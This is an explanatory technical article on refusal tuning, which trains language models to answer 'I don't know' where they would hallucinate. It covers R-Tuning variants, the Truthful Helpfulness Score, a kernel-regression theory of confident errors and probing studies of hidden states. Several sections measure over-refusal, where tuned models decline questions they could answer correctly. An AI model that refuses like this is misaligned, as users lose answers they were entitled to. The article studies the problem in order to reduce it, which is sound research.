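# Refusal tuning against hallucination: when training a model to abstain generalises to unseen errors

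## What refusal tuning is and how it is supposed to work

Refusal tuning trains a large language model to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise give a wrong answer. A language model will write a fluent sentence about an obscure politician's birthplace whether or not it learned that fact from its training text. When the sentence is false, researchers call it a hallucination. Refusal tuning uses a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of example questions to adjust the model's weights so that it declines questions it would get wrong and still answers the rest. It does not teach the model the missing facts. Researchers also call the method refusal-aware instruction tuning or abstention fine-tuning.

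Users rarely ask the exact questions in the training set. Refusal tuning is therefore useful only if the model also declines when it would make errors that the training set did not contain, while still answering the questions it would get right.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing

A model gets nearly all of its factual knowledge during pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Its parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, which mostly teaches it format and manner.

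Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, traced hallucination to a mismatch between these two stages. The people who write fine-tuning data do not check which facts a particular model holds, so some of the questions fall outside its parametric knowledge. The training target for those questions is still a specific, confident answer. Since the model has no fact to retrieve, it can learn to give an answer of the right type, such as a city for a "where" question or a profession for a "what does he do" question. When asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, one of their ordinarily tuned models answered "Music", although he was a physicist.

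This probably doesn't fully explain where guessing comes from. In the same paper, models that had only been pre-trained refused questions with no true answer between 2% and 28% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. So the habit of guessing was there before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made the 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models refuse less, but it made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more. The safer reading is that ordinary fine-tuning does little to remove the habit because it gives the model no examples of declining.

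### The recipe

Refusal tuning puts those examples in. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Take a set of questions with reference answers and have the model answer every one of them from memory.
2. Compare each answer with the reference. If the reference is Paris and the model wrote Paris, the question goes into the known set. If the model wrote something else, it goes into the unknown set.
3. Leave the answers to the known questions as they are. Replace the answers to the unknown questions with a refusal, or mark them with an expression of doubt.
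4. Fine-tune the model on both sets together.

The last step uses the standard cross-entropy loss, which for a target of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to each target token given the tokens before it, and the loss is small when those probabilities are high. Zhang and colleagues compute the loss only on the tokens of the answer and the expression of doubt, not on those of the question. Training therefore makes "I don't know" more probable after the unknown questions and the reference answer more probable after the known ones.

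The loss depends only on the questions and target strings, not on what the model knows. To reduce it, the model has to learn some feature that separates the questions paired with refusals from those paired with answers. That feature could be an internal trace of having failed to recall the fact. It could also be the topic (questions about minor footballers tend to be paired with refusals) or the wording of individual questions. All of these reduce the training loss, but only the internal trace would teach the model to abstain when it can't recall the answer, including on new questions.

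Whoever builds the training data has to choose several details. For a known question, *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the model's own correct responses as the target, while R-Tuning uses the reference answer. The proportion of refusals also varies, and *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains on four refusals for every ordinary answer. This proportion matters: Cheng and colleagues found that the more questions they labelled "I don't know", the more their model refused.

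### R-Tuning and its versions

R-Tuning is the usual reference point for refusal tuning. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) cites its broad adoption as a reason for choosing it, and applies it to models that consult retrieved documents before answering. The original R-Tuning paper worked with OpenLLaMA and LLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters and called refusal a "meta-skill" that is not tied to any one task. The dispute over generalisation starts from that claim. The name R-Tuning also covers several procedures, which teach slightly different things.

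The main version pads the correct answer in every training example, known or unknown, with a fixed question: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The target then ends in "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones. At test time the model writes an answer, then receives the fixed question and responds to it. Because the model always gives an answer first, a refusal occurs only if someone discards the answers marked "unsure".

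In the padding version, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer during training, because the reference answer stays in the text, even though it should follow wrong answers at test time. The model therefore cannot learn when to say "I am unsure" by checking whether the answer is right. It has to rely on the question, or on the internal state that the question produces.

The replacement version replaces the answer to an unknown question with a refusal, and this is what most later work means by refusal tuning. Zhang and colleagues drew the refusals from a list of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known" and "There is much debate". Some of these describe the world rather than the model. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the tuned model falsely replied that it is impossible to know (he died in Paris). Cheng and colleagues avoid this by using a single template about the model's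 own lack of knowledge. The R-Tuning paper gives two other reasons for preferring padding: replacement discards correct answers that could have served as training data, and a model that gives either an answer or a refusal provides no confidence value for ranking its answers.

The unsupervised version changes how the questions are split. The model answers each question ten times with some randomness, and the entropy of the ten answers measures its uncertainty:

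u = −Σ p(aⱼ) × ln p(aⱼ)

where p(aⱼ) is the share of the ten that gave answer aⱼ. Ten identical answers give u = 0. Seven of one answer and three of another give about 0.61, and ten different answers give ln 10, about 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure" and the other half get "I am sure". The split needs no reference answers, but the training text still contains them, so the procedure as a whole is not free of labels. The cut at one half is also arbitrary. A model that knew 80% of the questions would still learn to express doubt about 50% of them.

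Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use no reference answers at all. They compute the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of its own answer, then train the model to answer "I'm not sure" to the lowest-scoring questions and to repeat its own answer to the rest. On six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, they compared this with splitting the questions by whether the model's answer was correct. With both tuned models answering roughly the same share of questions, they detected no difference in the error rate, but they ran each training once and tested on 700 questions, so they could have missed a modest difference. Unlike a split by correctness, their method also trains the model to repeat wrong answers that it is confident in, and such confident errors made up 36% of all items.

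| Version | How it sorts the questions | Target for an "unknown" question |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, padding | One answer, compared with the reference | Correct answer, then "I am unsure" |
| R-Tuning, replacement | One answer, compared with the reference | One of 16 refusal phrases |
| R-Tuning, unsupervised | Entropy of ten answers, cut at the median | Correct answer, then "I am unsure" |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ten answers, all of which must be right to count as known | One fixed refusal |
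| Asaria and colleagues | The model's probability for its own answer | "I'm not sure" |

### A label for one model at one moment

In refusal tuning, the label "unknown" depends on both the question and the model, unlike labels in most machine-learning datasets, which describe only the example. Another model may well know the answer, so refusal data built for a small model would train a larger one to refuse questions it can answer. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues build what they call a model-specific "I don't know" dataset.

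The label also depends on the test used. If a model answers a question correctly in seven attempts out of ten, R-Tuning, which makes a single attempt, would most likely label the question known. Cheng and colleagues require ten correct answers out of ten by default, so they would label it unknown and train the model to refuse it. Neither label is wrong, because knowledge in these models comes in degrees and refusal tuning requires a cutoff.

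Fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, so labels collected beforehand begin to go out of date once training starts. Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that it already answered well, then tested it again. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model had initially given the correct option a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions, and that probability rose for 69% of them. On TriviaQA, which has open-ended trivia questions, the share was 12%. These figures overstate how many labels had become false, because the probability can rise without the answer changing from wrong to right. But they do show labels drifting, much more on MMLU than on TriviaQA. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence on one checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights) and the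 amount of questioning required as the drawbacks of building refusal data in advance.

### Abstention and safety refusal

The word "refusal" also covers declining a question because the answer could do harm. A chat model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer correctly. Abstention, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the term, means declining a question because the model is likely to get it wrong. A model can use nearly the same words in both cases.

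Refusing harmful requests and abstaining from questions the model would get wrong differ in what the model has to detect. Harmfulness is a property of the request, so a developer can write one set of refusals and train many models on it. But nobody can tell from a question alone whether a model will answer it correctly. "Where was Blaine Willenborg born?" looks no more dangerous or unusual than "Where was Napoleon born?", and the difference lies only in what the model has learned about the two men.

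Unanswerable questions are an intermediate case. One benchmark includes a question about the typical lifespan in the wild of the Leogoteo, an animal that does not exist. Every model should decline to answer, however much it knows, and it might do so by noticing an unfamiliar name or a false premise. Declining such questions is therefore weaker evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

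### Counting the outcomes

After tuning, the model answers each test question correctly, answers it wrongly or refuses it. The shares of questions with these outcomes are *c*, *w* and *r* respectively, so *c* + *w* + *r* = 1. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, *c* + *w*.

None of these figures is very useful alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model answers about 5% of all questions correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it kept only its most confident answers. Even declining questions at random lowers the share of all questions answered wrongly.

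Over-refusal means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly. Measuring it requires comparing the original and tuned models question by question. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the original model gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong, and two differently tuned models each get 30 right. Of the 50 questions that the original answered correctly, the first tuned model refuses 10 and gets 10 wrong. The second refuses 15 and gets 10 wrong, but it also corrects 5 of the original's wrong answers. Both totals fall by 20, which overstates the number of correct answers lost to refusal.

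To get a single score that takes account of both wrong and lost answers, the same paper proposes the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). Plot a model as a point, with its correct rate on the horizontal axis and its wrong rate on the vertical. The original model is the point (*c*₀, *w*₀), the tuned model is (*c*, *w*), and a perfect model is (1, 0). Draw a line from the origin to each point. THS is the cross product of the tuned model's line with the original's, divided by the cross product of the perfect model's line with the original's:

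THS = (*c* × *w*₀ − *w* × *c*₀) / (1 × *w*₀ − 0 × *c*₀)

The denominator is just *w*₀, and dividing through leaves

THS = *c* − *w* × (*c*₀ / *w*₀)

The score is the correct rate minus a penalty for wrong answers, and the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, random refusal scores zero. Withholding a random share of the answers shrinks *c*₀ and *w*₀ by the same factor, so the model's point moves along its line towards the origin and the two terms cancel.

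If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong before tuning, THS subtracts 60/40 = 1.5 points for each wrong answer. If tuning leaves 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 refused, THS is 50 − 20 × 1.5 = 20. If the model instead refuses the same number of questions at random, about 42 right and 28 wrong remain, and THS is 42 − 28 × 1.5 = 0.

| Outcome for 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Refused | THS |
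|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| After refusal tuning | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Random refusal of 30% | 42 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuses exactly the wrong answers | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Never refuses, answers slightly better | 65 | 35 | 0 | 12.5 |

A negative score means that the tuned model has a worse ratio of right to wrong answers than the original had.

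The last row of the table shows that a model can earn a positive THS without refusing any questions, by becoming more accurate. This is a weakness because the score mixes skill at declining with skill at answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two by comparing methods at the same coverage and measuring how many wrong answers the training corrected, how many right answers it broke, and what fraction of the refused questions the original model had got wrong. In the worked example, if tuning changed no answers and only withheld some, that fraction is 20 out of 30 (about 67%), compared with 40% for random refusal.

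THS values are also hard to compare across tests, because the penalty for a wrong answer depends on the original model's results on each test. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct initially answered 80.6% of multiple-choice science questions correctly and 19.5% incorrectly, so each wrong answer offset more than four correct ones. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, it initially got 40.3% right and 59.7% wrong, so each wrong answer offset about two-thirds of a correct one.

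### What counts as an unseen error

Every study of refusal tuning tests on questions that were not in the training data. Beyond that, "unseen" has at least five meanings, and a model that handles one kind of novelty may fail on another.

The mildest test of whether abstention generalises is a new subject. Zhang and colleagues divided ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts such as people's citizenship, into 31 domains. They trained on questions from 15 domains and tested on the other 16, with the same format and style of question.

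When the type of question changes, the model has to detect something different. For example, a model that has learned to decline factual questions it got wrong may then face questions with a false premise ("List the reason why mice can catch cats"), or a request for a whole biography instead of a single name.

Testing on a new dataset usually changes several things at once. Zhu and colleagues train on TriviaQA and test on Natural Questions, which differ in wording, difficulty and what people wanted to know. Papers generally report such tests as "out-of-domain", the same label R-Tuning gives to its held-out subjects, so readers cannot tell from the label alone how far the test questions are from the training ones.

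Testing on a new cause of error is harder to arrange and easier to overlook. A model may get a birthplace wrong because it has learned almost nothing about the person, or because it has learned a strong but misleading association, such as a link between a surname and a country. Two datasets can look very different and still produce mostly errors from ignorance, so successful transfer between them is weak evidence of how the model handles misleading associations. The confident errors that Asaria and colleagues report show that a refusal set can leave out a whole class of mistakes. However, these errors are not a fair test of transfer to that class, because the model was trained to keep those answers.

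Lastly, the prompt can change while the questions stay the same. Zhu and colleagues include an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the answer is unknown, in training and testing, and R-Tuning's padding version asks the model whether it is sure. Ordinary users don't give such cues. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a refusal instruction in half of the prompts, then removed it from all of the test prompts. Accuracy on unanswerable questions, where the right response is to decline, fell to zero. This was a single experiment that used reinforcement learning instead of supervised refusals, so it does not show that refusal tuning would fail in the same way. But it does mean that a good result under a prompt that invites refusal does not replace a test without one.

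## Theory: what errors must have in common for refusal to transfer

A refusal-tuned model responds to a new question using only its weights and the question's wording. It will decline if the question produces an internal state similar to those that training linked to refusal. The theory of refusal tuning is therefore mostly about which errors come from similar states, and whether correct answers come from them too.

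### Refusal as classification

As a language model processes a question, each layer computes a hidden state for each token, which is a long vector of numbers. The output layer turns the final hidden state *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If refusals always begin with the same token, the log-odds of refusing, as against starting an answer with some token *a*, are

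ln [P(refuse) / P(*a*)] = (W_refuse − W_a) · *h* + (b_refuse − b_a)

where W_refuse and W_a are the output layer's weight vectors for the two tokens and the b terms are constants. This is a linear classifier. On one side of a flat boundary in the space of hidden states refusal is more probable than *a*, and on the other side it is less probable.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) explains that the known and unknown labels reflect the initial model's answers. A tuned model therefore has to use its own hidden states to predict the mistakes of its untuned version.

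Fine-tuning can move the boundary. It usually changes the earlier layers too, so it can also move the hidden states. But it can't use a clue that is in neither the question nor the weights.

### Coherence and separability

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that refusal generalises only if the hallucinated training examples share a feature pattern that the model can learn and recognise in new cases.

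Cheang and colleagues apply this condition to two kinds of error. Unassociated hallucinations draw little on anything the model learned about the subject, while associated hallucinations come from strong but misleading links. For example, a model asked for the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston may give the unassociated answer "Portland". A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, although he was born in Honolulu. The researchers expect refusal to transfer well among unassociated hallucinations and badly among associated ones.

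They give two different reasons for the difficulty with associated hallucinations. In the introduction, they attribute it to overlap, because the hidden states behind these errors look like those behind correct answers. In the section on refusal tuning, they attribute it to diversity, because the errors look too unlike one another to have a common pattern. The shared-pattern requirement therefore contains two conditions, that the errors resemble one another (coherence) and that they differ from correct answers (separability).

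Errors can differ widely from one another and still be easy to separate from correct answers. Suppose every hidden state has one coordinate that equals +1 for errors and −1 for correct answers, plus a random part of squared length 4 that depends on the subject. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two errors in this example have an average similarity of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, yet the first coordinate identifies every error. Cheang and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.2 among associated hallucinations in a late layer of Llama-3-8B, and about the same among correct answers. Such low similarity doesn't show that the errors lack a common feature. The overlap they also measured between these hallucinations and correct answers is a more serious obstacle to separating the two.

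Even when errors share no common feature, more training data can make up for their diversity. Suppose errors fall into 1,000 equally frequent patterns, all far from correct answers, and one training example is enough to teach each pattern. A random sample of 1,000 errors would miss about 37% of the patterns, since (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37. A sample of 5,000 would miss about 0.7%. Real patterns are neither equally frequent nor so easy to learn, but more data still leaves fewer of them unlearned.

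More training data doesn't remove the overlap between the hidden states of questions the model answers correctly and those it answers incorrectly. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and cannot tell their hidden states apart. A million more such questions would give a better estimate of the 30% error rate, but would not show which questions the model gets wrong. If the model refuses half of the 100 questions, it will on average lose 35 correct answers and avoid 15 wrong ones. This is no better than random refusal, which has a Truthful Helpfulness Score of zero.

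An experimenter could tell the two obstacles apart by training on increasing numbers of associated hallucinations. If diversity is the problem, refusals of new errors should rise while refusals of correct answers stay low, but if overlap is the problem, both should rise. Cheang and colleagues trained on 1,000 errors of each kind and did not vary the number, so their tuning results fit either explanation.

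Even if the two classes overlap in the original model's hidden states, they may separate after training. A model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace may also have stored "Honolulu", and may produce it when the question is worded differently. Fine-tuning might bring that conflict into the hidden state and so make the error recognisable. More data is therefore useless only for errors where no such clue exists.

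### What training does where errors and correct answers overlap

Cross-entropy training has a predictable result where the hidden states overlap. Consider a group of training questions so alike internally that the model must give them all the same probability *p* of refusal. Let *n*ᵣ of them have refusals as targets and *n*ₐ have answers. The part of the loss that depends on *p* is

L(*p*) = −*n*ᵣ ln *p* − *n*ₐ ln(1 − *p*)

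The first term falls as *p* rises and the second term grows. Setting the slope to zero gives the minimum:

*p* = *n*ᵣ / (*n*ᵣ + *n*ₐ)

The probability that the model says "I don't know" therefore approaches the share of refusal labels among nearby training examples. If developers sampled from these probabilities, the model would refuse that share of the questions. But evaluations mostly use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the model refuses every time if most of the nearby examples have refusal labels.

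The share *p* depends on how the developer mixes the data. Cheang and colleagues train on equal numbers of answers and refusals, so *p* is 50% where errors and correct answers overlap completely, and small chance differences in training determine whether the model answers. Zhu and colleagues use four refusals for every answer, which raises *p* to 80% in such a region. With greedy decoding, the model would then refuse every question there, including those the original model answered correctly.

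Partial overlap calls for a comparison of densities. With *A* answers to *R* refusals in the training data, the odds of refusal at a hidden state *h* approach

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*R* / *A*) × (density of errors at *h*) / (density of correct answers at *h*)

Suppose a hidden state is three times as likely to occur with a correct answer as with an error. Training on a 1:1 mix of correct answers and errors gives refusal odds of 1/3, or a 25% chance, so the model answers under greedy decoding. With a 1:4 mix, the odds rise to 4/3, or a 57% chance, and the model refuses. The evidence in the hidden state is the same in both cases, and the mix changes only how much evidence of error the model needs before it refuses. Reinforcement learning can control this threshold through the rewards for right, wrong and withheld answers.

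The table applies the formula to a model that originally gets 60% of questions right. A 3:2 mix keeps the natural proportions of right and wrong answers. The last column gives the original model's chance of error at which refusal becomes more likely than answering.

| Answers to refusals | Chance of refusal under complete overlap | Result of greedy decoding there | Refuses when the chance of error exceeds |
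|---|---|---|---|
| 3:2 | 40% | Always answers | 50% |
| 1:1 | 50% | Tie | 40% |
| 1:4 | 80% | Always refuses | 14% |

With greedy decoding, a model can refuse even when the probability of refusal, *p*, is below 50%. This is because all refusals in a dataset may have the same wording, while the probability of answering is often split among several names. If the most likely answer has a share *m* of the remaining probability, the model refuses whenever *p* exceeds *m*/(1 + *m*). For example, if *m* is 60%, it refuses when *p* exceeds 37.5%.

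Published results depart from this idealised account in both directions. After Zhu and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on their 1:4 mix, using the plain split by correctness, it answered 63.9% of MMLU questions correctly and 21.6% wrongly, and refused only 14.5%. Overlap clearly wasn't complete, but partial overlap doesn't explain the result either. At the minimum of the loss, a model trained on a 1:4 mix answers a question only where correct answers are more than four times as dense as errors, and no more than a quarter of all errors can lie in such places. The tuned model still made about two-thirds as many errors as the original. Training probably stopped well short of the minimum, or fitted individual questions without pooling similar ones. In either case, much of the model's tendency to answer would survive.

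*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a departure in the other direction. The team trained small models on profiles of invented people and varied how strongly surnames predicted attributes such as birth city. Refusals made up 12% of the fine-tuning data in the detailed runs, yet under strong correlations almost all of the accuracy lost on known people came from over-refusal. If refusal labels were spread evenly at 12%, refusal would be the most likely response only where the favourite answer had less than about 14% of the probability not assigned to refusal. That seems unlikely when the surname strongly suggests one answer. Refusals may have been denser than 12% around some kinds of name, or the models may have learned one repeated refusal sentence faster than thousands of separate facts. The local share of refusal labels is a useful first approximation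 to what a tuned model does, but the overall share alone doesn't predict its refusal rate.

### Sorting by certainty instead of correctness

If conflicting labels on similar questions cause over-refusal, a developer could choose training examples that conflict less. Zhu and colleagues propose this in their method CRaFT and support it with an argument about how correctness and certainty depend on the hidden state.

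For the correct token *t*, they derive how the softmax probability *p*ₜ responds to a change in the hidden state *r*:

∂*p*ₜ/∂*r* = *p*ₜ (Wₜ − Σ *p*ⱼ Wⱼ)

They argue that a small change in *r* can abruptly switch the predicted token and make *p*ₜ jump, so two nearly identical questions can get opposite labels. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the output distribution, which changes only slightly with a small change in *r* because entropy and its gradient are continuous. They conclude that similar questions have similar certainty but can differ in correctness.

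The conclusion about labels holds, but the explanation is partly wrong. Softmax probabilities are smooth, as the gradient formula shows, so *p*ₜ doesn't jump, but the decoded answer can. Suppose a model chooses between options A and B, A is correct, and A's score rises from 0.02 below B's to 0.02 above it. The probability of A rises from 49.5% to 50.5%, while the entropy stays at about 0.69. Greedy decoding switches from B to A, and a label based on that answer switches from "unknown" to "known".

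Any cutoff on a smooth quantity creates the same problem. If the developer had labelled questions by whether their entropy exceeded 0.5, questions at 0.499 and 0.501 would also have received opposite labels. CRaFT avoids this by keeping the correct answers with the highest certainty, assigning refusals to the wrong answers with the lowest certainty, and dropping the examples in between. A developer could create a similar gap with correctness by keeping only questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

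Entropy depends only on the hidden state, whereas correctness also depends on a fact about the world, a deeper difference that the smoothness argument leaves out. Two people's similar names may produce nearly the same hidden state and the same predicted birthplace, and the prediction may be true for only one of them. If a model puts 95% of its probability on one of two options, the entropy is about 0.20 whether that option is right or wrong.

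CRaFT's selection therefore reduces conflict partly by leaving out the hardest errors. It favours uncertain wrong answers as refusal examples, so confident mistakes tend to drop out of the training set. The remaining answer and refusal examples are easier to separate, and a model trained on them may well refuse fewer questions that it can answer. But the model learns something closer to "decline when uncertain" than "decline when wrong", so there is little reason to expect it to catch new errors that it makes confidently.

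### When generalisation itself produces confidence

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical account of why language models make some errors with confidence. They replace the language model with kernel regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Kernel regression predicts a new point's label from the labels of training points, weighted by their similarity to the new point.

Each input is a random point on a high-dimensional sphere, with a label of +1 or −1. A correlated region covers a fraction of about ρ of the sphere. In one half of this region, 99% of labels are +1, and in the other half, 99% are −1. The region represents patterns such as the link between surnames ending in "-kov" and Russian birthplaces. The rest of the sphere is a noisy region where each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a model can know a label there only by memorising it.

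The predictor *f* minimises

(1/N) Σ (*f*(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖*f*‖²

over N training points. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second, with weight λ, penalises complicated functions. The best prediction for an unseen point is the average label around it. This is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the positive half of the correlated region, −0.98 in the negative half, and 0 in the noisy region. Wang and colleagues take the size of the prediction, |*f*(x)|, as the model's confidence, and a detector flags a hallucination when it falls below a fixed threshold τ. A good detector would pass the training points and flag unseen ones.

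With a positive λ and a fixed kernel, the predictor approaches these averages everywhere as the data grows. It becomes confident about unseen points in the correlated region and loses confidence even about training points in the noisy region, so the detector fails in both regions.

Setting λ to zero forces the predictor to match every training label exactly, which is closer to a language model that has memorised many facts. Under some conditions the predictor can still be accurate elsewhere, which is called benign overfitting. One way to achieve this is to add a narrow spike to a broad kernel. The spike pulls the function to each training label and leaves it almost unchanged a short distance away. The detector now works in the noisy region, where training points have confidence 1 and unseen points have confidence near 0. But in the correlated region, unseen points still have confidence near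 0.98, so any fixed threshold below 0.98 accepts them.

Wang and colleagues also describe a predictor whose kernel narrows enough, as the data grows, that no training point influences any other. With λ = 0, it returns the exact label at each training point and 0 almost everywhere else. This makes every unseen point easy to flag, but the predictor learns nothing from the correlated region, even when a pattern there holds 99% of the time.

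| Confidence of the predictor | Trained, correlated | Unseen, correlated | Trained, noisy | Unseen, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive λ, fixed kernel | About 0.98 | About 0.98 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| λ = 0, benign overfitting | 1 | About 0.98 | 1 | Near 0 |
| λ = 0, very narrow kernel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a detector cannot tell 0.98 from 1, we can roughly estimate its AUROC in the benign case. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random unseen point as more suspect than a random training point, counting ties as half. An unseen point falls in the noisy region with probability 1 − ρ and is then easy to spot. Otherwise it ties with the training point, so AUROC = (1 − ρ) + ρ/2 = 1 − ρ/2. AUROC therefore falls from 1, which is perfect detection, at ρ = 0 to 0.55 at ρ = 0.9, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues found the same downward trend when they trained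 small neural networks on this data.

The theorem is stated for every point of the correlated region, but in the benign case the proof bounds only the average error over points, so it supports high confidence at nearly all of them. The theorem also doesn't cover thresholds above 0.98. In the table, a threshold of 0.99 would separate training points at exactly 1 from unseen points near 0.98. That gap exists only because the model assumes 1% label noise, and ordinary variation in a real model's confidence could easily hide it.

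A larger issue is that the setup counts any prediction about a point absent from training as a hallucination, so the detector has to flag it even if it is true. In the correlated region, a confident guess about an unseen point is right 99% of the time, so a model that refused all such points would mostly be over-refusing. The theorem shows that confidence cannot distinguish memory from reliable inference, which is a different task from distinguishing true answers from false ones. For weaker correlations, its conclusion may not hold. If surnames predicted birthplaces 70% of the time, the average label would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the unseen points. The errors that confidence would still miss are rare exceptions to a strong rule. Nothing in the input distinguishes these exceptions from the cases that follow the rule, so they fail the separability condition completely.

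Wang and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, including Transformers, through a theory in which extremely wide networks behave like kernel regression. In that limit, internal features stay essentially fixed during training, whereas real language models learn new ones, possibly including one that records whether a name is familiar. The theorem also has no refusal option and no fine-tuning stage, and its detector uses only the size of a single output. A refusal-tuned model can draw on its whole hidden state, which could differ between recalled and inferred facts even when the model is equally confident in both.

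## Studies of internal states: which errors look different from correct answers

Before any refusal tuning, researchers can measure whether a model's hidden states separate its errors from its correct answers. They record the hidden states while the model answers questions, then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from those states whether the answer is wrong. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Most of these studies find a usable signal of error, but their conclusions differ on which errors produce it and what it represents.

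### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues ran the most direct test of their distinction between associated and unassociated hallucinations. They took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The prompts covered four relations: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed every prompt.

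To sort the wrong answers, the researchers ran the prompts again while blocking attention from the subject's tokens. Attention moves information between tokens, so the block keeps whatever the model has computed about the person from reaching the position where it answers. They then measured how far the probabilities of the next token shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

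P is the distribution before the block and Q the distribution after it. The divergence is 0 when they are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. Cheang and colleagues labelled an error associated if it shifted by more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise.

| LLaMA-3-8B | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
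| Share among the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share among the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Average cosine similarity within the group, layer 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Silhouette score against correct answers | – | 0.002 | 0.397 |
| AUROC of a probe on the last token | – | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUROC of the answer's probability | – | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, but these were concentrated on well-known people. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Associated errors made up 29% of errors in the most popular third of their scale and about 1% in the least popular third. Famous subjects probably make up a larger share of people's everyday questions than of this dataset, so the share of associated errors in ordinary use could be well above 16%.

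The similarity figures are computed from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, which is "is" in all four templates. In the early layers these states are nearly alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. In the middle layers the model brings in information about the person, and the states for correct answers and associated errors spread out in many directions. The model brings in less of this information for unassociated errors, so their states stay closer together.

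The silhouette score compares a point's average distance *a* to its own group with its average distance *b* to the other group, as (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means the point is about as far from its own group as from the other. As with low cosine similarity, a classifier might still separate associated errors from correct answers even though their near-zero score suggests complete overlap. For example, if one coordinate were +1 for errors and −1 for correct answers, and the random rest of each vector had a squared length of 400, that coordinate would identify every error. The silhouette score would still be only about 0.0025.

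Probes are a better test because they can be trained to detect such a coordinate. For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. The AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors shows that the hidden states contain some evidence of them, whereas the answer's probability was about as good as chance, at 0.49. The contrast was similar in Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones.

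At a middle threshold, the LLaMA probe for associated errors flagged 60.1% of those errors and wrongly flagged 32.1% of correct answers. A model that refused every flagged answer would avoid about 845 of the 1,406 associated errors but lose about 1,125 of the 3,506 correct answers. With the probe for unassociated errors, it would avoid about 6,400 errors and lose about 260 correct answers. A refusal-tuned model with no better evidence than these probes would face the same trade-offs.

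### How much the labels decide in advance

The average shift of correct answers is a convenient but arbitrary cutoff. Many correct answers must fall below that average, so they would count as "unassociated" if they were wrong. Errors just above and just below the cutoff get different labels even though the model depends on the subject almost equally in both. The counts of 1,406 and 7,381 therefore come from dividing a continuous scale and are not evidence of two natural kinds of error. Moving the cutoff would also change the measured contrast between the two groups.

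The rule is also more likely to class an error as associated when the model gave it a high probability. Suppose the block reduces the probability of the model's top answer to zero, and count all other answers as one alternative. The divergence is 0.53 if the top answer had a probability of 90%, but only 0.12 if it had 30%, although the model depended on the subject for that answer in both cases. This partly explains why probability can't distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

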